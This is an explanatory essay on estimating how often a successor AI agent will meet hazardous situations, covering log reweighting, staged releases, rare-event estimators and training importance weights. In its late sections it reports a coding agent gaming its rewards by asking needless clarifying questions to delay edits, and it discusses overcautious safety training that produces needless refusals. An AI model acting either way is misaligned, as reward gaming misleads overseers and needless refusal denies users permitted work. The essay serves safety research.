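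Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, since each of the 100 office hazards now counts three times. The standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.36 per 10,000 if hazards arise independently. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which reweights a survey, describes the added variance as modest when the target shares are correct and the groups aren't too small. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 4.9 to 6.3, which is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

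Sometimes the developer has separate forecasts for two features but not for their combination. The sales team might predict how much work will be unattended, and the product team how many sessions will have live credentials. One option is to calculate a weight for each feature and multiply the two. *Agent Skills in the Wild* does this for the site an add-on came from and whether it contains scripts. This gives the right shares only if scripts are equally common on both sites. Unattended agent sessions are probably more likely than others to have live credentials, so multiplying the weights would overcount sessions with both features.

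The survey of AI assistants has a similar problem, because it has adoption rates by age and by education but not for each combination of the two. It uses *iterative proportional fitting*, which a developer could apply to an old table of sessions. The developer scales the rows to match one forecast, then the columns to match the other, and repeats until both fit. This keeps the old relationship between unattended work and live credentials, which is usually better than assuming there is none. But if the new agent changes that relationship, the fitted table will be wrong.

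### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the hazard frequency within each group is the same for the successor as for the predecessor, apart from any explicit correction like the 1.5. This assumption can fail when a group mixes sessions with very different hazard frequencies.

Suppose 10% of the predecessor's unattended coding sessions had production credentials, and that those sessions had 62 hazards per 10,000 while the rest had 2. The group's average is 0.10 × 62 + 0.90 × 2 = 8, as in the table. If customers give the successor production credentials in 30% of unattended coding sessions, the average becomes 0.30 × 62 + 0.70 × 2 = 20, and the overall forecast rises from 5.6 to 8.6. A developer who adjusted only for the shares of the three types of work would miss this increase, even if they predicted those shares perfectly.

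Splitting unattended coding by credentials fixes the problem, provided the developer can forecast the new 30% share. Splitting it by programming language probably wouldn't help, because a split is useful only if the feature affects how often the hazard occurs and its share is likely to change.

Using too many groups can also distort the forecast. If the developer divides the 50,000 office sessions into 50 equal groups, each has 1,000 sessions and an average of two hazards. Even if all the groups were equally hazardous, about one in seven would have none by chance, and a developer who gave such a group more weight in the forecast would mistake luck for safety. Adding half a case to each count, as Williams and colleagues do, avoids frequencies of zero, but here it would add 25 imaginary hazards to the 100 real ones. A statistical model that pulls the estimates for small groups towards those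 for similar groups usually works better.

The hardest case is a group with no past traffic. Suppose 5% of the successor's sessions, a third of its office work, will be unattended, which the predecessor's product didn't allow. The weight for those sessions would be 5% divided by zero, so reweighting can't be used for them. The other groups contribute 0.6 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.6 per 10,000, and the new one contributes 0.05 times a frequency that nobody has measured.

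The developer can still make an educated guess. If unattended office work is as hazardous as supervised office work, at 20 per 10,000, the total is again 5.6. But in coding, unattended sessions are eight times as hazardous as interactive ones. If the same ratio holds for office work, the frequency is 160 per 10,000 and the total is 12.6. The developer can't tell from the old logs which guess is closer.

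### When to give a range

Reporting a forecast of "between 5.6 and 12.6" is more honest than reporting the midpoint of 9.1, because neither end comes from a measured frequency for the new group. Forecasters should give a range instead of a single number whenever untested assumptions change the forecast more than sampling error does and the difference would affect a decision.

Software engineers have a standard way to find out which assumptions matter. They start with an *operational profile*, a list of the kinds of input a program receives and the probability of each. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a process that updates the profile for a changed environment, finds the parts most sensitive to change, and assigns extra tests to them.

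In the agent example, moving one percentage point of sessions from interactive coding to office work adds 0.19 per 10,000 to the forecast, while moving it to unattended coding adds 0.07. So the developer should focus most on forecasting the share of office work.

It might then calculate a low and a high scenario, setting aside the possibility of unattended office work:

| Scenario | Interactive | Unattended | Office | Increase within unattended coding | Hazards per 10,000 |
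|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 25% | 10% | None | 4.7 |
| Central | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.5× | 6.6 |
| High | 55% | 25% | 20% | 2× | 8.6 |

At 3,000,000 sessions a month, the successor would meet about 1,400 to 2,600 hazardous situations. A team that can review 3,000 a month can plan with the central estimate, but a team that can review only 2,000 needs to know that the upper end of the range exceeds its capacity.

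The developer shouldn't call this a 95% range, because it reflects somebody's judgement about plausible shares, and no data support a particular probability that the true value lies inside it. The developer should report sampling error separately, or readers may conclude from the width of the range that more old logs are needed.

### Updating the forecast with early use

In a *staged release*, a developer releases the successor to a limited group first. The developer can then combine the forecast with what happens in that group's sessions, for instance by treating the forecast as a certain amount of earlier evidence.

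Let λ be the true number of hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions. A *gamma distribution* can describe the developer's uncertainty about λ before the release. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a / b. Here b is the amount of evidence the forecast is worth, in units of 10,000 sessions, and a is the number of hazards that evidence would contain. Taking the forecast of 5.6 as worth 10,000 sessions gives a = 5.6 and b = 1, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 11.

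If hazards arise independently at rate λ, their number in n units of sessions follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing x of them is proportional to λ^x × e^(−nλ). Multiplying this by the density above gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b. The updated mean is therefore

(a + x) / (b + n)

If the staged release produces 18 hazardous situations in 20,000 sessions, the updated estimate is (5.6 + 18) / (1 + 2) ≈ 7.9 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 11. The new sessions alone would give 9.0. The updated estimate is two-thirds of the way from 5.6 to 9.0 because the new evidence has twice the weight the developer gave the forecast. Starting from 6.6 instead of 5.6 would raise the result only to 8.2.

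It may seem wasteful to treat a forecast from 1,000,000 logged sessions as if it were worth 10,000. But those sessions show how often the *predecessor* met hazards, and the developer has reasons to expect a different frequency for the successor. Here is how the choice affects the update:

| Forecast treated as worth | Estimate after 18 hazards in 20,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 |
| 10,000 sessions | 7.9 |
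| 100,000 sessions | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 sessions | 5.7 |

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns about the last row. The more data engineers have for an old system, the more slowly their estimate for a new one moves to the correct failure rate, and the new system rarely runs long enough to make up for it. In the agent example, suppose the successor's true frequency is 9 and new sessions match it. Bringing the estimate up to 8 takes 2.4 million new sessions if the forecast counts as a million sessions, but 24,000 if it counts as 10,000.

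The size of the old system's record therefore shouldn't determine how much weight the forecast gets. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends modelling the expected change from the old system to the new one, which it says only expert judgement can assess. For agents, a replay can supply part of that judgement. The developer can then choose a weight that matches how far off it thinks the forecast could be. Treating the forecast as worth 10,000 sessions implies a standard deviation of 42% here. Treating it as worth 100,000 implies 13%, which would be overconfident for a forecast that depends on guesses about office work.

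Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same choice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how much a fatality-free record in City A shows about a car's safety after it moves to City B, where the weather and traffic differ, or gets a new version of its software. It treats the fatality rates before and after the change as separate unknowns and calculates how many new fatality-free miles the car needs to support a given claim about the second rate. Assuming a single rate would let a long record in City A outweigh the evidence from City B.

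### Who uses the new agent first

The 7.9 figure has a serious weakness, because it depends on the staged release having the same mix of work as the general release. People who sign up early for a new agent often want to do things the old one couldn't, so they may bring much more unattended and office work.

Suppose the 20,000 sessions divided as follows. The last column updates each group's frequency separately, treating the old frequency as worth 10,000 sessions in every group:

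| Type of work | Sessions | Hazards expected at old frequencies | Hazards found | Updated frequency per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive coding | 6,000 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Unattended coding | 8,000 | 6.4 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Office work on live accounts | 6,000 | 12.0 | 7 | 16.9 |

The old frequencies predict 19 hazards for this mix, and the developer found 18. So the staged release gives no reason to think that hazards have become more common within groups overall. Weighting the updated frequencies by the forecast shares gives

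0.60 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 10.0 + 0.15 × 16.9 ≈ 5.8 per 10,000

which is close to the original forecast. Nearly all of the rise to 7.9 came from the early users' unusual mix of work. (The weight given to the old frequencies isn't the reason: reweighting the staged-release counts alone gives 5.9.)

The early mix may still help. If 30% of the first sessions are office work, the developer should ask whether an estimate of 15% is too low for the general release. It should also track the share as it admits more users. If the share falls steadily, enthusiasts probably account for most of the excess.

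Reweighting can correct for how much of the traffic is office work, but not for differences between office sessions. A developer's own staff know the agent's weaknesses and can ask the people who built it for help. They may stop a bad plan sooner than a customer would, or give the agent more access because they trust it. They also work inside one company's systems, with that company's safeguards. A staff session that updates an internal spreadsheet may be in the same group as a customer's session that updates a payroll, but its hazards could be quite different.

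*Reliability Models for Smartphone Applications* (2021) criticises a similar shortcut in ordinary software. Managers often extrapolate failure data from testing to the period after release, which assumes that people will use the program much as testers did. According to the paper, this assumption is invalid for phone apps because millions of people use them in different ways and on different devices.

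Inviting customers at random would remove much of the bias. A developer could draw accounts at random from each type of customer and invite extra office customers, since it most needs to learn about them. It would then reweight to correct for the extra invitations. Some customers will decline, and those who accept may still be keener, but the developer can at least compare how the two groups used the earlier model.

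A staged release also covers a short period. New users may check every command at first and switch to automatic approval after a month, so the hazards of long-term use won't have appeared yet. If the developer disables a feature for safety during the staged release, such as writing to live accounts, the release provides no evidence about what will happen once that feature is enabled.

### Hazards that never appeared in the logs

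A hazard that never occurred in the predecessor's logs could still be common enough to matter. If its true frequency is p per session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. This is why the upper limit used earlier for samples with no cases was 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

If the predecessor never met a particular hazard in 1,000,000 sessions, the upper limit on the hazard's frequency is about 3 per million. A successor with the same frequency could meet it up to nine times in 3,000,000 sessions. This limit assumes that the developer would have recognised every case. If the developer's classifier catches only half of them, the limit rises to about 6 per million.

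The limit holds only for the predecessor's mix of sessions. Suppose the hazard can arise only in unattended office work, and only 2,000 of the million sessions, all from a small trial, were of that kind. The limit within that group is 3/2,000, or 1,500 per million. If the group grows to 15% of the successor's sessions, the limit on the overall frequency becomes 0.15 × 1,500 = 225 per million, which is 75 times the limit from the full logs. If the logs contained no such sessions, they could not be used to set a limit.

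The rule of three applies to a hazard the developer already knows to look for. To estimate how much trouble comes from kinds of hazard that nobody has seen, it can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

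We can see why by removing one hazard at random from the collection. Its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example. The chance of that is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of hazards. The chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind should be about the same.

Suppose reviewers sort the predecessor's 300 hazardous situations into kinds and find 12 kinds with only one example each. Then about 12/300, or 4%, of hazardous situations should belong to kinds that haven't appeared yet. At a rate of 3.0 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions, that is about 12 situations of unseen kinds per million sessions. If another five kinds appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval for the 4% runs from 1% to 7%, which gives an upper limit of about 21 per million.

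The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the hazards, so they should fix the definitions before counting. If they treat every situation as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. The simple fraction also assumes that every hazard had the same chance of entering the collection, which isn't true in two-stage sampling.

Good–Turing shares the main limitation of the rule of three, since it predicts only what more of the same traffic would bring. The 4% covers rare hazards that the predecessor could have met but happened not to, but excludes hazards that depend on a tool it didn't have. Even if a million more sessions of interactive coding reduced the estimate almost to zero, unattended office work could still bring dozens of new kinds of hazard in its first week.

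Searching for unknown kinds of misalignment also takes more data than ruling out a known kind. If a known behaviour never appeared in Williams and colleagues' sample of about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.4 per 100,000, roughly a seventh of their limit for new kinds. Their limit is higher because their audit needed ten examples to detect a new kind, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

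OpenAI gives a practical limit for deployment simulation of about one case in 200,000 messages, but the rate per session is higher when agent sessions are long. If a session has 20 messages and each case occurs in a different session, the limit is one in 10,000 sessions, the same as the frequency of hazards in interactive coding. At 3,000,000 sessions a month, a behaviour at that limit would occur 300 times a month.

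### What methods for rare outputs add

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate probabilities below this limit. All of them estimate how often a model produces some output, given a set or distribution of inputs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how a model will behave over many more queries. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular undesired behaviour. A query that produces nothing bad in a single attempt may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

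They found that the highest probabilities increase with the number of queries in a regular way. If the riskiest query in a set has probability p, then −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. The next steps are 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. So among 100,000 queries, the riskiest should have a probability of about 10^(−2.56), or one in 360. (In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.)

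Forecasts about misuse made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the risk from 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. That is far from precise, but without a forecast, a test that showed no failures would give no warning. The experiments extend to at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test. The forecasts can be sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, because only a few of them determine the trend.

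A developer could adapt this method to situations that agents create. It could replay the riskiest old tasks hundreds of times, rather than once, and estimate each task's chance of leading the successor into a hazardous state. A task with a one-in-200 chance would probably look harmless in a single replay. This might give a much better estimate of how often hazards arise in *old* kinds of work, though nobody seems to have tested the method for that purpose.

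*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses samples from unsafe models to reduce the compute needed to estimate the probability that a given query produces a harmful answer. The efficiency matters because checking one answer per query can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when researchers took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

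The same experiments show how much the phrasing of a request matters. The researchers had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request, rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer that knew the first probability exactly could still underestimate the chance for users who send the rephrased version by a factor of hundreds of millions. The researchers leave modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating frequencies for that "in-the-wild" distribution to future work.

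Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest getting suitable queries from past traffic or a small beta test, but add that a beta test doesn't account for changes over time. They also note that users may use a more capable model in new settings, and they didn't test how accurate their forecasts are when that happens. Their closest experiment used 100,000 sets of standing instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. A language model wrote those instructions, so the number of sets in each field doesn't indicate how many customers will build agents for that field.

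Other methods estimate even smaller probabilities by specifying the inputs completely. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 for small models with up to four layers. They used explicit rules to generate inputs, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters, and checked the estimates against about four billion random samples. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uses the same setup. Nobody can write such rules for the tasks customers will bring to an agent next year.

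*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of work to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, without access to their internals. The method creates prompts from a fixed random process and estimates, in stages, how often they lead to excessively long or repetitive answers. If 10% of prompts pass a first severity threshold, 10% of variations on those pass a second, and 3% of variations on the prompts that passed the second reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03, or 3 in 10,000. In some cases this took as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities varied substantially with the process that created the prompts, and the researchers caution that these probabilities are not estimates of "deployment prevalence".

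For a new environment, even a developer with a perfect estimate of the model's behaviour still needs to know how often hazardous situations arise. Suppose one of these methods established that the successor damages a customer's accounts in exactly 1% of the hazardous situations that arise in unattended office work. That work makes up 150,000 sessions (5% of 3,000,000), and the frequency of hazardous situations in it could be between 20 and 160 per 10,000 sessions. The developer should then expect between 300 and 2,400 hazardous situations, and between 3 and 24 damaging sessions. To narrow that range, it needs data from sessions in which people use the agent for unattended office work.

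## What do errors in the frequencies do to training weights?

Developers can also use estimated frequencies while training the agent. If hazardous situations arise in 0.03% of tasks in deployment, 10,000 training episodes (attempts at a task) with the same proportions contain about three of them, too few to learn much from. Raising the hazards' share of training to 10% gives the agent 1,000.

*Off-Environment RL with Rare Events* (Ciosek and Whiteson) describes the same problem for a helicopter learning to fly in a simulator. Some rare winds can crash the helicopter, but they occur too seldom in ordinary training for it to learn a response. The paper's method makes influential conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for the change in frequency. It substantially outperformed ordinary training on several versions of a car-control task and on a simulated robot arm.

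The correction is an *importance weight*:

weight = estimated share of deployment / share of training

The training algorithm multiplies each episode's contribution by its weight. Hazardous episodes get a weight of 0.0003 / 0.10 = 0.003, and ordinary ones get 0.9997 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11.

Suppose 0.03% was right for the predecessor, but the successor's different mix of work raises the true share to 0.056%. The correct weight is 0.0056, so the developer's weight is too small by a factor of 1.87. If privacy limits also hid some of the predecessor's hazards, the error is larger.

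### Weighting by frequency alone

In every hundred training episodes, the ten hazardous ones have a combined weight of 10 × 0.003 = 0.03, and the other ninety have about 99.97. The hazardous episodes therefore carry 0.03% of the total weight, as if the developer had never added any. A single ordinary episode counts 37 times as much as all ten hazardous ones together.

The extra episodes still make training less noisy. When 10,000 episodes contain an average of only three hazards, chance typically shifts the count by more than half that average. With an average of 1,000, the shift is about 3%. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) found a similar benefit in a simulated telecommunications network where links failed on about 0.9% of days. Its algorithm raised this to 15.5% and weighted the results to correct for the increase. The resulting estimate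 of the network's long-run value settled quickly, while the estimate from natural frequencies was noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

Frank and colleagues assumed that the true frequency was known, and expected it to be hard to learn from data in practice. They also assumed that rare events occur independently of what the agent does, which excludes situations the agent creates. An agent that learns not to search for tokens will meet fewer such situations as training goes on, so a weight that was right at the start will become too large.

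### Estimates of zero

If a hazard never appeared in the logs and the developer estimates its frequency as zero, its weight is zero too. Even a thousand episodes about unattended office work would then have no effect on the agent. With luck, the agent might still learn something useful from similar hazards that have a positive weight.

When a hazard never appears in 1,000,000 sessions, the rule of three gives a frequency of 3 per million, which is a better estimate than zero. If the hazard makes up 1% of training, its weight is then 0.0003. This is still tiny, but unlike a weight of zero, it can grow if the developer also accounts for the severity of the harm.

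No weight can make up for a situation that is missing from training. The usual condition for importance weighting is that anything that can occur in deployment must also be able to occur in training (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*).

### Adding severity

Weighting by frequency alone treats a deleted database like any other failed task, unless the reward already reflects the difference. A developer can correct this by multiplying the weight by the severity of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as failing an ordinary task, the hazard weight rises from 0.003 to 3, and the ten hazardous episodes carry 23% of the total weight.

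| Severity, relative to a failed task | Hazards' share of the weight at 0.03% | At 0.056% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.056% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 85% |

Only the product of frequency and severity matters, so underestimating severity by a factor of 1.87 does the same damage as underestimating frequency by that factor. Severity is probably harder to estimate. It isn't obvious whether PocketOS's 30-hour outage was 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a failed bug fix. Anthropic's severity scale doesn't settle this, because it ranks harms without measuring how many times worse one is than another.

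If the frequency could be off by a factor of 2 and the severity, independently, by a factor of 10, their product could be off by a factor of about 11. Knowing the frequency exactly would only reduce that to 10.

An error in the weight doesn't always change what the agent learns. If it can reliably recognise a live database, it can learn to ask before deleting anything there and to carry on elsewhere. The weights matter more when it can't tell the difference. Suppose it must either always ask before deleting or never ask, and that a needless question costs 1 and a wrong deletion costs S. Asking is better when

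p × S > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the share of hazardous sessions. At 0.03%, asking pays if a deletion is more than about 3,300 times as bad as a needless question, and at 0.056% if it is more than about 1,800 times as bad. If the true ratio is 2,500, the underestimate teaches the agent not to ask when it should. If the ratio is 10,000, the agent learns to ask either way.

### Do large networks respond to the weights?

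Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to how many pictures the networks classified as dogs.

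A large network can classify every training picture correctly, so it doesn't have to misclassify cats to get dogs right. As Wang and colleagues explain, giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and copies don't move a boundary that already separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain why the effect of the weights fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

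The effect of the weights fades slowly, though. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) supports this. In a small test with handwritten digits, two digits had a tenth as many examples as the other two. The network needed 183 steps to tell the rare digits apart without weights, but only about 70 with them. In the simplified model that the paper analyses, training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights.

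Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' lack of lasting effect to the usual loss function, the formula that scores a network's mistakes, rather than to the network's size. With a loss that shrinks more slowly as the network becomes confident, the weights have a lasting effect, but the best weight is no longer the plain ratio. In one case they worked out mathematically, it was roughly the cube of the imbalance between the classes, and cubing would turn an error of 1.87× into 6.5×. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the square root, which would reduce the same error to 1.37×. *Importance Tempering* (2022) finds that the best setting varies with the type of shift, so a developer would have to find it by experiment.

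These studies are about classifiers with fixed right answers. Agents also learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards, and an episode's weight may not reliably indicate how much it influences that training. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) found that some tasks produce much larger updates to a language model than others without improving performance more. If hazardous episodes produced updates a fifth as large as those from ordinary episodes, that would matter more than the error of 1.87×.

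Some episodes produce no update, whatever their weight. GRPO, a common method, has the agent attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above average. If the agent behaves well in 99% of attempts at a hazardous task, every attempt in a group of eight will be good about 92% of the time. If good attempts all score the same, the agent learns nothing from those groups.

A developer can change the mix of episodes instead of weighting them. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions, even though weighting didn't. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in machine translation, using 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs but only 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Showing the Romanian examples more often had the same average effect as giving them more weight, but the updates were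 steadier and the model learned faster. The model was also more likely to overfit, getting better at the Romanian training examples but worse at new ones.

So a developer who wants hazards to have 23% of the influence could make them 23% of the episodes and use no weights, provided it has enough different hazardous episodes. This wouldn't remove the frequency error, because the developer would still choose 23% when the correct share was 36%.

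### The cost of too much weight

Giving hazards far more weight than the estimates suggest, as a precaution, can produce an agent that refuses harmless work or keeps interrupting. Evidence on refusals comes mainly from chat models. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers greatly increased the number of harmful requests in its safety training without adding general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. When the developers then varied only the share of general data, needless refusals fell as that share rose to 50% but increased again at 60%, while safety began to decline at 40%.

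*DataRx* (2026) reports that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. It also reports that adding safety data sometimes made attacks more successful, and suggests that the models may have overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the examples. An agent could likewise learn to be careful only with the databases in its training episodes.

The trade-off also depends on how a developer trains the model. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the rates of needless refusals and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

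Training on harmless examples that closely resemble the hazards seems to reduce needless caution. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested training data that paired requests a model should refuse with similar ones it should answer. In two models, this cut needless refusals near the boundary by about 50 percentage points, while correct refusals fell by only 3 to 4 points. For an agent, each episode with a live database could be paired with a nearly identical one that uses a disposable copy. The agent would then have to learn to check which kind of database it is using, instead of becoming wary of databases in general.

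For agents, needless questions may be the bigger problem. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's coding agent learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did this to game its rewards, not because hazards were overweighted, but an agent that faces heavy penalties for rare mistakes could easily learn the same habit. If overweighting added one needless question to 1% of 3,000,000 monthly sessions, users would face 30,000 extra interruptions a month, or about 18 for every hazardous situation if those occur in 0.056% of sessions. Some users would probably respond by switching to automatic approval.

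### Ways to limit the damage

A *minimum weight* is the simplest protection against estimates of zero. With a minimum of 1, a hazard that fills 10% of training keeps about 9% of the total weight even if its estimated frequency is zero. But the influence of any hazard whose weight would otherwise fall below the minimum depends on how many episodes the developer wrote for it. Writing twice as many would roughly double its influence, even with no change in deployment.

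A *cap* on weights addresses the opposite problem. At a severity of 10,000, each hazardous episode has a weight of 30, so ten episodes outweigh the other ninety by three to one. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The hundred episodes carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. A cap of 10 raises that to 36, but it has the same effect as assuming the hazard is a third as severe as the developer believes. The cap therefore removes the most weight from the hazards with the highest expected harm, and it doesn't correct the weights of those whose frequency was underestimated.

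The developer could instead use the upper end of the forecast range, which was 0.086% in the scenarios for the successor. If the true share is 0.056%, the weight is too large by a factor of 1.5, which is a smaller error than 1.87 and in the more cautious direction. However, this estimate is cautious only if the range contains the true share, and unattended office work could push the share to 0.126%. Cautious estimates for many hazards also add up. If a developer lists 100 kinds of hazard that never appeared in a million sessions and assumes 3 per million for each, together they come to 0.03%, as much as all the hazards that did appear.

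At the extreme, this becomes training for the worst case. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) shows that when an algorithm kept raising the weight of whichever task the model did worst on, that task's weight quickly approached one, leaving almost none for the other tasks.

A *constraint* doesn't use the frequency. The developer might allow the agent to do damage in at most 1% of episodes with each kind of hazard, however rare, and train it to do ordinary work as well as possible within that limit. The algorithm raises a hazard's weight while the agent's rate of damage is above the limit and lowers it while the rate is below. The 1.87× error and an estimate of zero therefore make no difference, as long as training includes the hazard.

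The limit may, however, burden ordinary users with many needless questions because of a very rare hazard. If meeting the limit requires 30,000 needless questions a month and the hazard arises three times a month, the agent asks 10,000 needless questions for each hazardous situation. If the agent can't meet the limit at all, the weight keeps rising until the other training goals have little effect. Checking that the agent meets the limit also takes many episodes. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that its damage rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without any damage.

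A sensible compromise is probably to use constraints for the few hazards that would do the worst and least reversible harm, and weights with a minimum value for the rest. No published work seems to compare these remedies for agents.

### What developers have published

No developer seems to have published an account of setting an agent's training weights from logs. Williams and colleagues describe using simulated conversations for audits and forecasts, but not to set training weights.

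Cursor avoids part of the problem by training its agent on live sessions with real users and producing a new version every five hours. The training mix then matches current use, so no one has to estimate frequencies. But rare hazards are as rare in training as in use, and the agent's mistakes could damage a customer's systems.

A developer could measure how much the frequencies matter by training two copies of an agent, one with weights based on 0.03% and the other on 0.056%. If the second copy did as well as the first on both hazardous and ordinary tasks, more precise frequencies would be of little use for setting the weights.
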